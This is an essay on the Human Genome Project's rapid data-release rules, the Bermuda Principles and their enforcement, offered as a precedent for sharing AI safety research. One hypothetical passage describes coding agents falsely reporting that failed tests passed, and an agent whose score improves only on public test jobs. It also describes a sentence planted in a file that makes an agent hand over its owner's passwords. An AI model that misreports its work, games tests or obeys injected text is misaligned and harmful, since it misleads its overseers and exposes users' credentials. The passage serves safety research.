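# Rapid data-release rules in genomics as a precedent for sharing AI safety research

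## What genome centers produced and what an AI safety program produces

Rapid data-release rules in genomics are agreements under which laboratories put DNA sequence into public databases soon after producing it, without waiting to publish a paper. The best known are the Bermuda Principles of 1996, under which the leaders of the Human Genome Project (HGP) agreed to release human sequence daily. Participants at a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale later set out the responsibilities that funders, producers and users of the data have to one another. Other large biology projects have since adopted similar rules, which are an obvious model for any field in which many groups need the same results quickly. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, may be such a field. Whether similar rules would suit it depends first on what genomics and AI safety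 laboratories each produce.

### The Human Genome Project

The HGP was a publicly and charitably funded international effort that produced the first reference sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The sequence gives the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters along the human chromosomes. Scientists use a reference sequence as a standard for comparing their own samples, and it need not come from one person. According to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, about 70 percent of the HGP's reference sequence came from one anonymous donor and the rest from 19 others. The project's laboratories also sequenced five organisms that biologists use as experimental stand-ins, including yeast, the mouse and the nematode worm *C. elegans*.

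The planners expected to spend $3 billion over 15 years. NHGRI considers that close to the true cost, though there were too many funders to calculate an exact total. In the United States the money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. In Britain the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for the human sequencing, and the Medical Research Council paid for the worm sequencing. France, Germany and Japan ran their own programs within the project, and China joined in 1999. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of data sharing in the HGP, puts the NIH and the Wellcome Trust's joint share of the human sequencing at 90 percent. Because they funded so much of the work, these two could set conditions that a laboratory would find hard to refuse.

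Researchers at 20 universities and research centers did the sequencing. The two centers most important to the history of data release were the Sanger Centre, near Cambridge in England, which John Sulston directed, and Robert Waterston's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. Both ran more like assembly lines than ordinary biology laboratories. Morgan (2011), who managed the project for the Wellcome Trust, recalls in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* that Sulston thought the chicken sheds of a poultry research centre would do as premises. The Trust instead bought a former engineering research station and had more than 80 staff there by the end of 1993. By the mid-1990s, the Sanger Centre had 17 sequencing groups, ten of them working on human DNA.

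In June 2000 the consortium announced a draft that covered 90 percent of the genome, with more than 150,000 gaps. The April 2003 version covered 92 percent, with fewer than 400 gaps and fewer errors, and another consortium filled in the rest in 2022. The nearly three years of work between the draft and the 2003 version mostly joined and corrected sequence that users could already read, so it mattered a lot whether they had to wait for the finished version.

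### One piece of DNA, from fragment to database

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only a few hundred letters of DNA at a time, so the centers worked with fragments of chromosomes. Technicians cut human DNA into pieces and spliced each piece into a bacterium or a yeast cell, which copied the piece as it multiplied. Biologists call each copied piece a clone. The centers used overlaps between clones to map their order, and a center could then take one clone from the map and sequence it.

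The center broke the clone into smaller random fragments and sequenced them. Software then joined the overlapping sequences into longer continuous stretches called contigs, which biologists measure in kilobases (kb, 1,000 letters) and megabases (Mb, a million letters). Much of this work relied on two programs from the laboratory of the computational biologist Phil Green, *phred*, which scored the reliability of each letter, and *phrap*, which assembled the fragments. The center could therefore produce contigs quickly, but finishing was slow because people had to close the gaps between contigs and recheck doubtful letters. Maxson Jones and colleagues call finishing the major bottleneck in completing any genome.

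The sequence of a stretch of human chromosome 17, catalogue number AC000003, went through three phases in public. *Database Divisions and Homology Search Files* (Ouellette and Boguski, 1997) uses it as the worked example in a guide to GenBank, the public sequence database run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). At phase 1, the record held several separate pieces of sequence from one clone, whose order and orientation were still unknown. At phase 2, the pieces were in order but had gaps between them. At phase 3, the sequence had no gaps and an assumed error rate of at most one letter in 10,000. The catalogue number stayed the same throughout, and searching for it returned only the latest version. Each version also had its own identifier, which users could still use to retrieve older versions, according to NCBI's *Phase 1, 2, and 3 Sequence Examples*.

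GenBank kept unfinished sequences in a separate division. According to NCBI's *High-Throughput Genomic Sequences*, each record there carried a prominent warning that the sequence was unfinished and might contain errors. A record moved to the main collection only when it met the standard for finished sequence, and some records with no gaps remained in the separate division because their quality scores were too low.

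A record needed contigs longer than 2 kb to enter the division for unfinished sequence. A length like this can serve as a release trigger, the measurable condition that starts the deadline for release. Sulston and Waterston had proposed 1 kb at Bermuda the year before Ouellette and Boguski wrote, as the shortest contig likely to be accurate. A computer could check either length, so neither the center nor its funder had to judge whether the data were interesting or ready. NCBI later added a phase 0 for the first few readings of a clone, which were too fragmentary to study but let a center find out whether another center was already sequencing the same clone.

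GenBank, the DNA Data Bank of Japan and a European database set up by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory exchange data daily. NCBI tells authors that a laboratory therefore needs to submit its sequence to only one of the three. By 1997 GenBank held more than 1,000 Mb.

The center could have withheld its data at every step. It could hold its contigs until the finishers had closed the gaps, or hold the finished sequence until its own biologists had marked the genes and written a paper. It could even deposit the sequence in GenBank and ask for it to be kept confidential. According to NCBI's *GenBank Overview*, GenBank would withhold a new record until a date the author chose, though not indefinitely, and would release it earlier if a paper citing the sequence was published. The INSDC, the joint body of the three databases, has a similar "private" status.

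### Why scientists hold data until publication

Molecular biologists customarily released data with the paper that reported them, and for a long time even that took some effort. After taking over GenBank in the early 1990s, NCBI had people scan the literature for sequences and type them in by hand. Journals had begun pressing authors in the late 1980s to deposit their own sequences, partly because raw DNA sequence was filling too many pages. In The Scientist's *Journal to Ask For Prior Filing Of Gene Data*, Richard Walker, an editor who planned to demand proof of deposit, said of his authors, "Most people won't do it unless they are forced to." By 1992 at least 36 journals made deposit a condition of publication. The editor of *Nature* refused to, and some published sequences took a year or more to reach a public database. The Protein Data Bank, which holds protein structures, gave data producers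 even more protection by restricting some of its data for up to four years after publication.

Scientists had real reasons to withhold data. Biologists win jobs, grants and tenure with papers, and the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In the search for the genes behind cystic fibrosis, Huntington's disease and other inherited disorders, locating and sequencing a single gene could take ten years, and a rival who saw the data early might finish before the people who had produced them. The German mapper André Rosenthal recalled that research materials were "hot objects" and that "people fought for them." The pressure to publish quickly was weaker at Sulston's laboratory in Cambridge than among other worm biologists, who had dissertations to finish or tenure to earn, and Maxson Jones and colleagues record some tension between them.

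Delaying release to check for errors protects the data's users as well as its producers. A wrong letter or a badly joined contig can lead another laboratory to look for a gene that is not there. Sulston and Waterston, later the leading advocates of daily release, withheld unfinished sequence through 1993 because they did not want colleagues to build on it. They relaxed this policy only when *phred* and *phrap* had made early assemblies more reliable, so their openness was partly a response to better software.

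Patents also gave universities and companies a stake in when data was released. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and small businesses have the first right to patent inventions made with public research money. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, obtained the first patent on a human gene in 1982, for a hormone gene of 654 letters. Sequence that is already public counts as prior art, which can defeat a later patent claim, so a laboratory that posts its data overnight may lose the chance to patent what it finds. Stephen Ceci reported in the 1980s that fear of losing patents or funding was the most important reason people in biotechnology didn't share data, which suggests that money mattered as much as scientific credit in that part of the field.

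### An AI safety program and its outputs

An AI safety research program could be organized in a similar way. Several separate organizations with the same funders would direct many engineers, who would run experiments on existing AI models. Much of what they made would be for other people to use, as it was at the genome centers. A safety output is anything such a program produces that others could use, whether a dataset, a tool, a test, a trained model or a finding.

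A single investigation can yield several of these products. Suppose a team suspects that coding agents, AI models that write and run software with little supervision, sometimes report that a program has passed its tests when it has failed them. The engineers first build a dataset by collecting a few thousand logs of agents at work and marking each agent's final report as true or false. They then write an evaluation tool that gives any model a series of programming jobs, some of them impossible, and counts how often the model reports success on the impossible ones.

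The engineers keep two hundred of the jobs on the team's own servers as a held-out test set, so that nobody else can train a model on them. Developers train models on enormous quantities of public text, and a model that had been trained on the jobs could score well without having become more honest.

To check whether its tool works, the team also trains a small model to make false claims about failed tests and sees whether the tool catches them. Researchers often call a deliberately flawed model like this a "model organism", after the worms and mice used in biology. Then, while trying the tool on a commercial agent, one of the engineers discovers by chance that a particular sentence, placed in a file the agent reads, makes the agent hand over its owner's passwords. She writes down the sentence and the steps that reproduce the effect, which gives the team a vulnerability report. Last, the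 team produces a research finding. When it trains an agent to do well on the tool's public jobs, the agent's false claims become rare on those jobs but stay as common as before on the private ones.

The clone from chromosome 17 produced one record, which improved over time, and one rule could cover it at every stage. This investigation has produced six objects, which differ in who needs them and in what a stranger could do with them. None has a measure of readiness as obvious as the length of a contig. The motives for waiting look more familiar. The engineers may want to publish first, a badly labelled dataset will mislead whoever builds on it, and a participating company may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The password sentence adds another motive, because somebody who reads the report could use it to steal. That concern hardly arose for the sequencers of an anonymous reference genome.

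The Human Genome Project released its DNA sequence to everyone, free of charge, within about a day of producing it. An AI safety program has to decide for each of its outputs who should get it (the developer of the affected model, the other organizations in the program, or anyone), how soon, and on what terms.

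## How daily release was devised and agreed, 1983 to 1996

Daily release began among biologists who studied the nematode worm. In 1983 Sulston, then at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, set out to map the worm's genome as an ordered set of overlapping clones. One or two laboratories could make and order the clones, but finding out which clone held which gene required people who knew about particular worm genes, and they worked in dozens of places. Sulston therefore sent out map data as he produced it, and other laboratories used it to place their own genes on his map. By the late 1980s there were about 100 worm laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan.

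BITNET, the academic computer network Sulston used, could not handle large files, and according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, he often had to wait a month or more before sending an update on magnetic tape.

The worm researchers shared mainly for practical reasons. Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis worked on the same map as the Cambridge group from the mid-1980s, and each needed the other's data to avoid duplicating work and to catch pieces joined in the wrong order. Both groups also held back from exploiting the data they produced. One worm researcher told the Bermuda meeting that the central laboratories "strictly refrain" from using the data before anybody else does. A small laboratory could therefore report where its gene lay with less fear that Cambridge would publish on it first.

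In 1989 Sulston, Waterston and their colleague Alan Coulson taped a nearly complete worm map to a wall at a conference in Cold Spring Harbor, New York. James Watson, who ran the NIH's part of the HGP, saw it and decided the human project should copy the worm researchers' methods, including their habit of sharing.

### From finished sequence to nightly posting

Sulston and Waterston moved to daily release in steps, some of which Waterston (2017) documented by quoting his old grant applications in emails to the historians. In October 1992 the two promised to send yeast and human sequence to the public databases as soon as it was complete, without waiting for a paper. In February 1994 they offered preliminary worm sequence to colleagues who asked for it. Later that year, after a workshop on human chromosome 22, Sulston told Waterston that the Sanger Centre would win other scientists' trust only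 if it made immediate release an absolute rule for all its worm, yeast and human sequence. The public databases did not yet accept unfinished sequence, so both centers posted it on their own sites.

Their August 1995 application for a pilot project in human sequencing contains the data-release rules they took to Bermuda six months later. The centers would post any contig longer than 1 kb as soon as staff had checked it for stray DNA from the cloning process. Nobody would review what the sequence contained. Finished sequence would go to the public databases within two weeks.

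Waterston has no notes on why they chose daily release. He thinks the reasons were better assembly software, good experience sharing data with colleagues in worm research, and perhaps their growing involvement in human sequencing. Even these two centers did not fully keep to the rule, because in January 1996, a month before the Bermuda meeting, St. Louis was updating its public files nightly but the Sanger Centre only weekly.

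### Yeast researchers and gene hunters

Yeast researchers also shared data before publication, but more slowly. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast mapper who later helped start human sequencing, usually gave his maps to collaborators early. He never released data daily, mostly because he worried about errors. In the European Community's yeast sequencing project, which began in 1989, some sequences were slow to reach the common database, which annoyed participants who preferred the worm researchers' customs. Olson told *Science* in 1992 that the project was following "standard scientific practice" as long as the data was available at publication. He and Sulston therefore disagreed about when to release data well before anyone proposed a rule for human DNA.

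Scientists hunting for human disease genes kept their data longer still. Some pooled materials, but on terms that protected whoever was ahead. Hans Lehrach's laboratory in London lent out a library of clones and gave borrowers between six months and a year to report what they found. CEPH, a French center for the study of human genetic variation, let collaborators keep results in a private database for up to a year, or until they published, but could not enforce the deadline.

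When Francis Collins was searching for the Huntington's disease gene at the University of Michigan, his team proposed a collaboration with Sulston, who replied that the data would have to go to everybody. Collins recalled being "taken aback". By about 1991 or 1992, Sulston and Waterston had persuaded him that there was no justification for holding on to sequence whose function nobody knew. In 1993 he became director of the National Center for Human Genome Research (NCHGR), the part of the NIH that funded the HGP, and he later wrote the NIH's data-release rules.

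### The six-month rule of 1992

The early HGP laboratories had no common practice. Some released sequence after every 40,000 letters and another after every 100,000. Some laboratory heads worried that early release would hurt junior scientists who needed papers. In 1992 the NIH and the Department of Energy required all the laboratories they funded to put maps and sequence in a public database within six months of generating them, even if no paper was ready. The agencies said the interval gave scientists time to check their data and "gain some scientific advantage" from their work. It also left time to apply for patents.

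Mark Guyer and Jane Peterson, who managed the program at the NIH, discussed this rule in a 2011 interview archived as *Informed consent* (University of Adelaide and Duke University). Guyer remembered it as a relatively radical idea for its time. Peterson said that it was "almost impossible to police", because the NIH had no good way to know what anyone had released, and the laboratories accused one another of claiming more work than they had deposited. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the NIH met little friction in enforcing the rule, which they attribute to the generous deadline. Another explanation is that the NIH could seldom tell when a laboratory had broken the rule, because the six months ran from the day the laboratory generated its data, and only the laboratory knew that date.

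### Patents on gene fragments

While the agencies were settling on six months, the NIH started a dispute that made any delay in releasing data look more dangerous. When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA, which biologists can copy back into DNA. A short stretch of this DNA copy, called an expressed sequence tag, is enough to identify the gene. Sequencing machines could produce hundreds of these tags without anyone learning what the genes did.

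In June 1991 Craig Venter, Mark Adams and their colleagues at the NIH's neurological institute announced tags for 600 proteins in the human brain. The day before they submitted the first paper, the NIH's technology transfer office applied for patents on the tags and the full-length gene copies they came from. Watson hated the applications and resigned after a dispute over them with the NIH director, Bernadine Healy. In Britain the Medical Research Council decided to file its own patents in self-defense, and its resource center temporarily suspended access to its gene-fragment data. The US patent office rejected the NIH's first applications in 1992, and Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, abandoned the effort in 1994.

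By then companies had taken up the idea. Venter and Adams left the NIH to run The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit laboratory in Maryland. The company Human Genome Sciences held patent rights to some of TIGR's results and passed exclusive rights for some uses to the drug maker SmithKline Beecham. Incyte and several other companies were also sequencing gene fragments.

The drug company Merck responded by paying to make the fragments public. Alan Williamson, a vice president for research there, feared that broad patents on poorly understood genes would force drug developers to get permission from many owners at once. Merck announced its Gene Index in 1994 and funded Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments and put the sequences in GenBank within 48 hours. Waterston recalls that speed was very important to Merck because it did not want to be seen as having special early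 access. By August 1995 his laboratory had released 163,000 sequences from 96,000 clones.

The Gene Index showed that one laboratory could release sequence within two days on a large scale, and that at least one big company saw a commercial advantage in such rapid release. Tags were easier to release quickly than genomic sequence, though. A tag is a short reading that needs no assembly, so Waterston's staff did not have to decide whether they had joined the pieces correctly.

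### The meeting in Bermuda

In January 1996 the NCHGR awarded its first pilot grants for large-scale human sequencing. About 99 percent of the human genome remained to be sequenced, and several countries were starting programs at once. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust organized a Trust-funded meeting at the Hamilton Princess Hotel in Bermuda from February 25 to 28. Wellcome Collection's *International Strategy Meetings*, an archive note on Sulston's papers, describes Bermuda as suitably neutral and gives the aim as agreeing who would sequence which regions. Data release was on the agenda but was not the main reason for the meeting. Morgan adds that Sulston, Waterston and their colleagues worried that human geneticists cooperated so little compared with worm researchers.

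The roughly 50 invitees included mappers, sequencers, computing specialists and officials from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for the sound recordings, *First international strategy meeting on human genome sequencing*, lists Venter, Adams and David Lipman, the director of NCBI, among the attendees. Olson, who had some idea of what would happen, boycotted the meeting.

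Maxson Jones and colleagues reconstruct the discussion from the transcript and from Collins's and Sulston's handwritten notes. In the opening session, each center described its plans and filled in a form listing the software, maps and clones it could share. One delegate accepted that public release was very important but thought the interval was open to debate. He said it could be hourly, weekly or monthly, and suggested about every three weeks. The second session turned to the worm and other model organisms. By that time, the two worm centers had sequenced 34 Mb and identified 6,000 genes.

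Sulston and Waterston made their proposal in an interlude before the third session. Collins wrote it down as immediate release of 1 kb contigs, and also noted that there should be no patents on genomic sequence. Guyer and Peterson later recalled that the proposal came up only at the end of the meeting and surprised the NIH staff. Collins's order of events is probably right because he made his notes at the time. Guyer and Peterson may have been remembering the drafting session.

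The argument over nightly release began in the third session. Delegates could point to slower rules that already worked. Projects mapping the mouse and human genomes had just cut their release interval from 90 days to 30, which still left time to clean up obvious errors. The US-funded project on the plant *Arabidopsis* had adopted a three-month rule. One delegate asked why a center couldn't finish a clone first, even if that took another week, since enough sloppy sequence was already public. Another said many people were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. He wanted a precedent of regular release and thought it too early to insist on nightly release.

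Sulston and Waterston answered with their experience of *BRCA2*, a gene linked to breast cancer. While several groups were racing to patent the gene, both centers had posted preliminary sequence from that region, and academic and commercial laboratories had used the data. One delegate told them he was "basically won over" because they were so powerful, though he was still a little uncomfortable about possible mismatches in ten megabases of unfinished sequence.

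Watson, Sulston and Waterston chaired the final session. Waterston led the discussion and edited the wording while Sulston wrote on a whiteboard. In the University of Adelaide and Duke University interview, Guyer recalled an argument over whether the shortest contig should be 1 kb or 2 kb. The proposed minimum kept shrinking until it was close to a single sequencing read, and then the group backed off and insisted on at least some assembly. He described the session as a race against time because the meeting had a fixed closing hour. The chairs asked for a show of hands, and people left quickly afterwards. Peterson remembered some unhappiness that they had agreed to something without discussing its consequences.

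### What the delegates agreed to

The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of genome scientists, issued the public version after participants had commented on the draft. The public version differs from the whiteboard in a few places. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* reproduces the public version.

| Subject | Whiteboard draft | HUGO's published text |
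|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Human genomic sequence from large-scale centers | The same, for centers "funded for the public good" |
| Unfinished sequence | Automatic release of assemblies over 1 kb, preferably daily | Release as soon as possible, with automatic daily release of assemblies over 1 kb "in some centres" |
| Finished sequence | Immediate submission to the public databases, with annotation | The same |
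| Purpose | Free public access for research and development, to maximize the benefit to society | The same, and to stop large centers gaining a privileged position |
| Funders | Urged to foster these policies | The same, with a note that legal constraints may make the principles hard for some centers to carry out |

The clause on unfinished sequence changed most. The recommendation on Sulston's whiteboard was that every large center release contigs automatically, preferably each day. In HUGO's version, every center should release them as soon as possible, and only some centers would do so daily. Guyer reported after the meeting that release might be as frequent as daily "but maybe weekly would do". A center that released its contigs weekly could therefore have claimed to follow the Bermuda Principles. Maxson Jones and colleagues call the daily standard partly aspirational, and the published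 wording supports that description.

Finished sequence had no automatic trigger like the 1 kb threshold for contigs. Centers had to submit it immediately, but only after their own staff had completed the work, so they largely controlled when this stricter deadline took effect. The early release of contigs made this less of a loophole, since users already had most of the sequence while they waited.

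The coverage clause limited the principles to large-scale sequencing, which left out most of genetics. A small team looking for one disease gene could keep its data private. Guyer has since had to remind colleagues that the delegates chose this limit deliberately and did not mean the principles for an individual investigator with an ordinary research grant.

HUGO's text also has a section on coordination, which dealt more directly than the rest with the problem the meeting was supposed to solve. Each large center was to tell HUGO which regions it intended to sequence, and HUGO would list them on a web page with links to the centers' own pages.

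The delegates discussed a clause on patents, but the text HUGO published does not include one. Collins's notes on the final session include the principle that raw genomic sequence is not appropriate to patent unless experiments have shown its function or its use in diagnosis. The delegates had trouble settling whether the HGP's leaders or HUGO should make such a statement. Guyer explained in a memo that year that the principles meant the HGP's sequencers would not try to patent what they produced. Morgan later described the principles as including a pledge not to seek patents, though the pledge was an understanding among those at the meeting.

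### Why release every day?

Supporters gave several reasons for daily release, but some were better reasons for releasing data early than for releasing it daily. One was coordination, since a center that could see what others had sequenced would not waste money repeating the work. But monthly updates would have prevented most duplication, and HUGO's list of planned regions would have helped even before sequencing began. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the goals of daily sharing seldom, if ever, required daily sharing.

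Under the six-month rule, the NIH could not tell which centers were behind. Frequent release let anyone compare a center's output with its promises. Waterston recalled that sequence did not count toward the project if it "wasn't out there". Elbert Branscomb, a physical mapper who later directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation". The delegate who feared baring his soul had objected to this kind of exposure.

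Quality was the most disputed point. Supporters thought early release would improve the sequence, because other groups could compare it with their own data and spot bad joins. Olson thought early release would circulate bad data. He wrote to Waterston after the meeting that no scientist should ever have to release raw data in real time. He later said that supervisors needed more than 24 hours to find out whether the machine had been running properly and whether the technician knew what he was doing. Olson favored open access and had no plans to patent anything, so nobody could dismiss his objection as self-interest. He also resented how the meeting had turned a technical question into a moral one.

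In *Science*, Venter and Adams urged caution in using or releasing results that had not been peer-reviewed or even thoroughly reviewed by their producers. They did not mind some centers choosing nightly release, but they objected to imposing it on every genome laboratory. They argued that big centers had the staff and software to post usable data each night, but that most other laboratories did not. Venter also thought it bad science to separate the people who produced data from the people who analyzed it.

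David Bentley, the head of human genetics at the Sanger Centre, defended daily release in an opposing article in the same journal. He and Sulston had set out their main answer that spring, while preparing for a conference. They wrote that daily release was only a "prerelease" that people could use or ignore, and that it did not lower the quality of the finished sequence. The Sanger Centre marked the prereleased files as incomplete and possibly misidentified, and told people to use them at their own risk.

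This answers the complaint about standards well. A biologist who wanted reliable sequence could still wait for it, and one who needed a rough version immediately was better off. It does less for a careless reader who ignores the label, or for scientists who then build on that reader's mistake. It also does not answer Venter and Adams's point about smaller laboratories, because adding a label takes almost no work but a nightly system of assembly, checking and posting needs people to run it. The published text dealt with that objection by limiting its request for daily release to "some centres". Sulston told Waterston afterwards that he thought he had explained the prerelease idea often enough, which suggests that part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding.

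Equal access is a better argument for daily release in particular. A few centers were about to receive most of the money for human sequencing. If they could read their own data for a month before anyone else, their biologists would have a month's head start on every interesting gene. With nightly posting, outsiders would be at most a day behind. Sulston made this argument to the meeting partly to protect the centers themselves. Guyer remembered him warning that the large grants would create animosity, and saying that the centers should release everything so that nobody could accuse them of hoarding.

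Some outsiders did use the data this way. Tom Maniatis, a biologist at Harvard, scanned it every night for genes active in nerve cells. Thomas Caskey, who was at the meeting, later said that almost every cell biologist he knew started the morning by checking the latest entries. These recollections come from people who liked the policy. They show that people outside the sequencing centers wanted unfinished sequence and could work with it, but not how much faster anyone made a discovery.

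The patent argument also depended on speed, because sequence could serve as prior art only once it was public. A rule that waited for a paper would not have stopped the NIH's 1991 patent applications, which its lawyers filed a day before the scientists submitted their paper. The six-month rule would not have prevented patents either, since the agencies had designed it to allow them. Even a month's delay would have given a center time to file.

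Guyer was sure that patents had come up at the first meeting, though Peterson did not remember it. Collins's notes and the transcript support Guyer. But the official accounts tended to leave patents out. The summary of the 1998 meeting, in records released by the National Institutes of Health (2012), gives coordination and early access for researchers as the reasons for the policy and does not mention patents there.

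The delegates objected to patent claims on sequence that nobody understood, but not to all gene patents. A company that took a public sequence, found out what the gene did and developed a test or drug from it could still apply for a patent in the United States. One delegate wanted the raw sequence in the public domain because he thought it would encourage "creative and patentable activity" by others. The delegates' position helped to win support from the officials and companies who wanted the HGP to produce new products and might have resisted a campaign against all patents.

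### How unanimous was the vote?

*International Large-Scale Sequencing Meeting* (1996), a report in the HGP newsletter Human Genome News, records that the attendees endorsed the principles "unanimously", and HUGO's text also refers to all participants. But according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the meeting's own report records that everyone voted in favor "on a personal basis" and that some centers might have legal difficulty in carrying out the principles.

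Collins's notes are consistent with a group that began divided and had no open dissenters by the end. He wrote "I think we agreed" in his notes from the interlude, before the main argument, and "endorsed unanimously" in those from the final session.

Later accounts suggest less agreement. LaDeana Hillier, a computing specialist from Waterston's laboratory, recalled delegates sitting in a U-shape, as if at the United Nations, while somebody asked each in turn whether they agreed. Morgan remembered dissent and wrote in 2011 that the principles "did not receive universal acclaim" and that some groups feared their institutions or governments would refuse to go along. Olson doubted that even a majority had supported the principles, but he was not there, so his opinion is weak evidence about the vote. It is better evidence that the attendees did not represent everyone who mattered, because he and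 Adams, who both opposed the rule, each ran a laboratory that had just won an NCHGR pilot grant.

Nobody has established whether Venter voted. Collins's and Sulston's notes record him as present at the start of the meeting. Sulston, Waterston and Morgan remember that he had to leave early and that the interlude was partly for his benefit. The fly geneticist Michael Ashburner insists that he stayed throughout. When the historians interviewed Venter in 2012, they still did not know whether he had attended the whiteboard session, and he could not remember how long he had stayed. Guyer recalls him complaining about the agreement on the trip back to Washington with Lipman, who was also unhappy. If Guyer is right, Venter probably stayed to the end, and either voted for a policy he disliked or did not raise his hand and nobody recorded it.

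Most likely, nobody formally voted against the agreement, though that doesn't show general enthusiasm. The delegates were short of time, two of the most productive sequencers in the world were asking for their support, and the text was loose enough for a reluctant center to accept. Morgan writes that the organizers also made acceptance a condition of continued membership in the sequencing "club".

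The vote could not bind anyone's employer or government. Collins later said that most people in the room had no authority to decide for whoever was "pulling the strings", and that he wasn't sure he had it himself. American law also prevented the NIH and the Department of Energy from simply forbidding their grantees to apply for patents. A laboratory had no formal duty to release its sequence early until its funder wrote one into the grant, as the Wellcome Trust and the NIH did later in 1996.

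## How the rule was enforced, 1996 to 1999

The project's two main funders started from very different positions when they wrote the Bermuda agreement into their grants. The Wellcome Trust was funding the Sanger Centre, whose staff already believed in daily release. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that the Trust's trustees and governors discussed the principles and then made them a condition of its grants for human sequencing. Morgan recalled that the Trust's leaders had wondered how it would work, but were persuaded by a warning that somebody might capture the data and patent it. By May the Sanger Centre had moved from weekly to daily updates of its public files.

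The NCHGR had to impose the rule on some grantees who disliked it, such as Olson and Adams. It was about to fund pilot projects at six American centers. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) put the budget at $18 million in the first year and $60 million over three years, or about $10 million for each center. On April 9, 1996, six weeks after the meeting, the agency announced that it would attach a data-release condition to these awards.

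The grant condition was looser than the agreement behind it. *Policy Regarding Intellectual Property of Human Genomic Sequence* (NHGRI, 1996) required each grantee to adopt a policy of rapid release to public databases. (The NCHGR became the National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, in 1997, and the document now carries the new name.) The terms did not mention daily release or contigs of 1 kb, and they set no consequences for a slow center. Collins still had strong leverage because these were pilot grants. If the pilots succeeded, the same agency would soon choose which centers got the money to sequence the rest of the genome.

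A center that disliked the terms had few alternatives. Maxson Jones and colleagues think that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which accounted for 90 percent of the human sequencing, could have completed the genome without anyone else. Even the Department of Energy, which had helped to start the project, went along. Aristides Patrinos, one of its leaders, was skeptical of nightly release, and the department never issued a formal policy, but by the 1997 meeting it was trying to hold its laboratories to the strictest reading of the principles. Patrinos later said that the NIH "could have very easily ignored us" if the department had protested.

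### Why the US agencies could not ban patents

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an American agency can limit a university's patent rights only through a formal finding called a determination of exceptional circumstances, not through an ordinary grant condition. Elke Jordan, the deputy director of the NCHGR, told *Science* in 1996 that neither the NIH nor the Department of Energy could "legally restrict researchers or their institutions from applying for patents".

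The NHGRI therefore discouraged patents on raw sequence. Its April policy repeated the Bermuda delegates' view of such patents and argued that patents on large blocks of sequence would deter companies from developing products, because the companies would struggle to protect their own later inventions. NHGRI's press release on the grants added that scientists who had shown a use for a sequence could still apply for a patent, and that patents encouraged companies to invest in tests and drugs. In the policy, the agency also reminded universities that they had to report inventions to it within two months of learning about them from the inventor. It would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence, and if discouragement failed, it would consider a formal determination to restrict patent rights under future grants.

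The NIH never made one. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that grantees seem to have avoided patents on raw sequence voluntarily, although some of the same centers were searching for genes and the project's laboratories did produce patents on genetic material. The warning may have helped, but grantees had other reasons not to seek patents. The patent office had already rejected the NIH's own applications on gene fragments, and a center that posted its sequence every night created prior art that could eventually defeat its own claims.

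In the United States, posting a sequence did not immediately prevent a laboratory from patenting it, because American law gave inventors a year's grace after publication. A laboratory could post a sequence, spend eleven months finding out what the gene did, and still file for a US patent. Many other countries had no grace period, and in Europe a laboratory that posted the same sequence might lose its chance immediately. In 1997 HUGO asked other countries to introduce a grace period, without success. Daily release therefore threatened commercial plans more in those countries than in the United States, which partly explains why the hardest arguments were with foreign governments.

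### Claims and promises

To enforce the rule, the funders also had to know what each center was doing. In 1997 the Bermuda delegates set rules for the Human Sequence Map Index, HUGO's public list of regions that centers planned to sequence. According to the summary reproduced by the U.S. Department of Energy, a claim lasted at most a year and had to cover at least 1 Mb. The center had to sequence everything between the DNA markers at each end. Paying to map a region did not reserve it for sequencing until the map was good enough to sequence from. A center could claim a total of about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year.

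Under this cap, a center that had released 20 Mb could claim about 60 Mb, or 2 percent of the genome. The formula counted only released sequence, so a center that withheld data could claim less of the genome the following year, without anyone having to prove that it had broken a rule.

The cap did not last long. At the 1998 meeting, several participants found it too restrictive for centers that were expanding quickly, according to the meeting report released by the National Institutes of Health. The Sanger Centre had finished 21.4 Mb in the past year, which would have entitled it to about 64 Mb, but it was working on the whole of chromosome 1, the largest human chromosome. Stanford had finished 0.35 Mb, so its limit was barely above the 1 Mb minimum. The delegates decided to list long-term mapping interests separately from short-term sequencing targets, and to treat every entry as an expression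 of interest that carried no exclusive right.

The Sanger Centre described its entry for chromosome 1 as a promise to deliver the complete sequence, and said it would make room for smaller groups interested in particular regions. Other participants worried that larger and longer-lasting claims would reduce the pressure to produce sequence without gaps. Their concern was reasonable, because the limits on size and duration were the only penalty built into the index.

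Each center also predicted its output for the coming year. The prediction appeared beside the actual figure in the next meeting's report, where delegates could compare the two. The table gives the 1998 figures for nine of the thirteen centers, in megabases of finished human sequence.

| Center | Promised for the year to February 1998 | Finished in that year | Total finished by February 1998 | Total in public databases |
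|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger Centre | 35 | 21.4 | 36.02 | 34.85 |
| Washington University | 24 | 19.7 | 24.5 | 22.6 |
| Whitehead Institute | 20 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Department of Energy's institute | 20 | 4.71 | 7.67 | 5.67 |
| Baylor College of Medicine | 12 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| TIGR | 11 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Jena (Germany) | 6 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Stanford University | 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
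| University of Tokyo | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| All thirteen centers | 156.4 | 75.16 | 116.26 | 107.85 |

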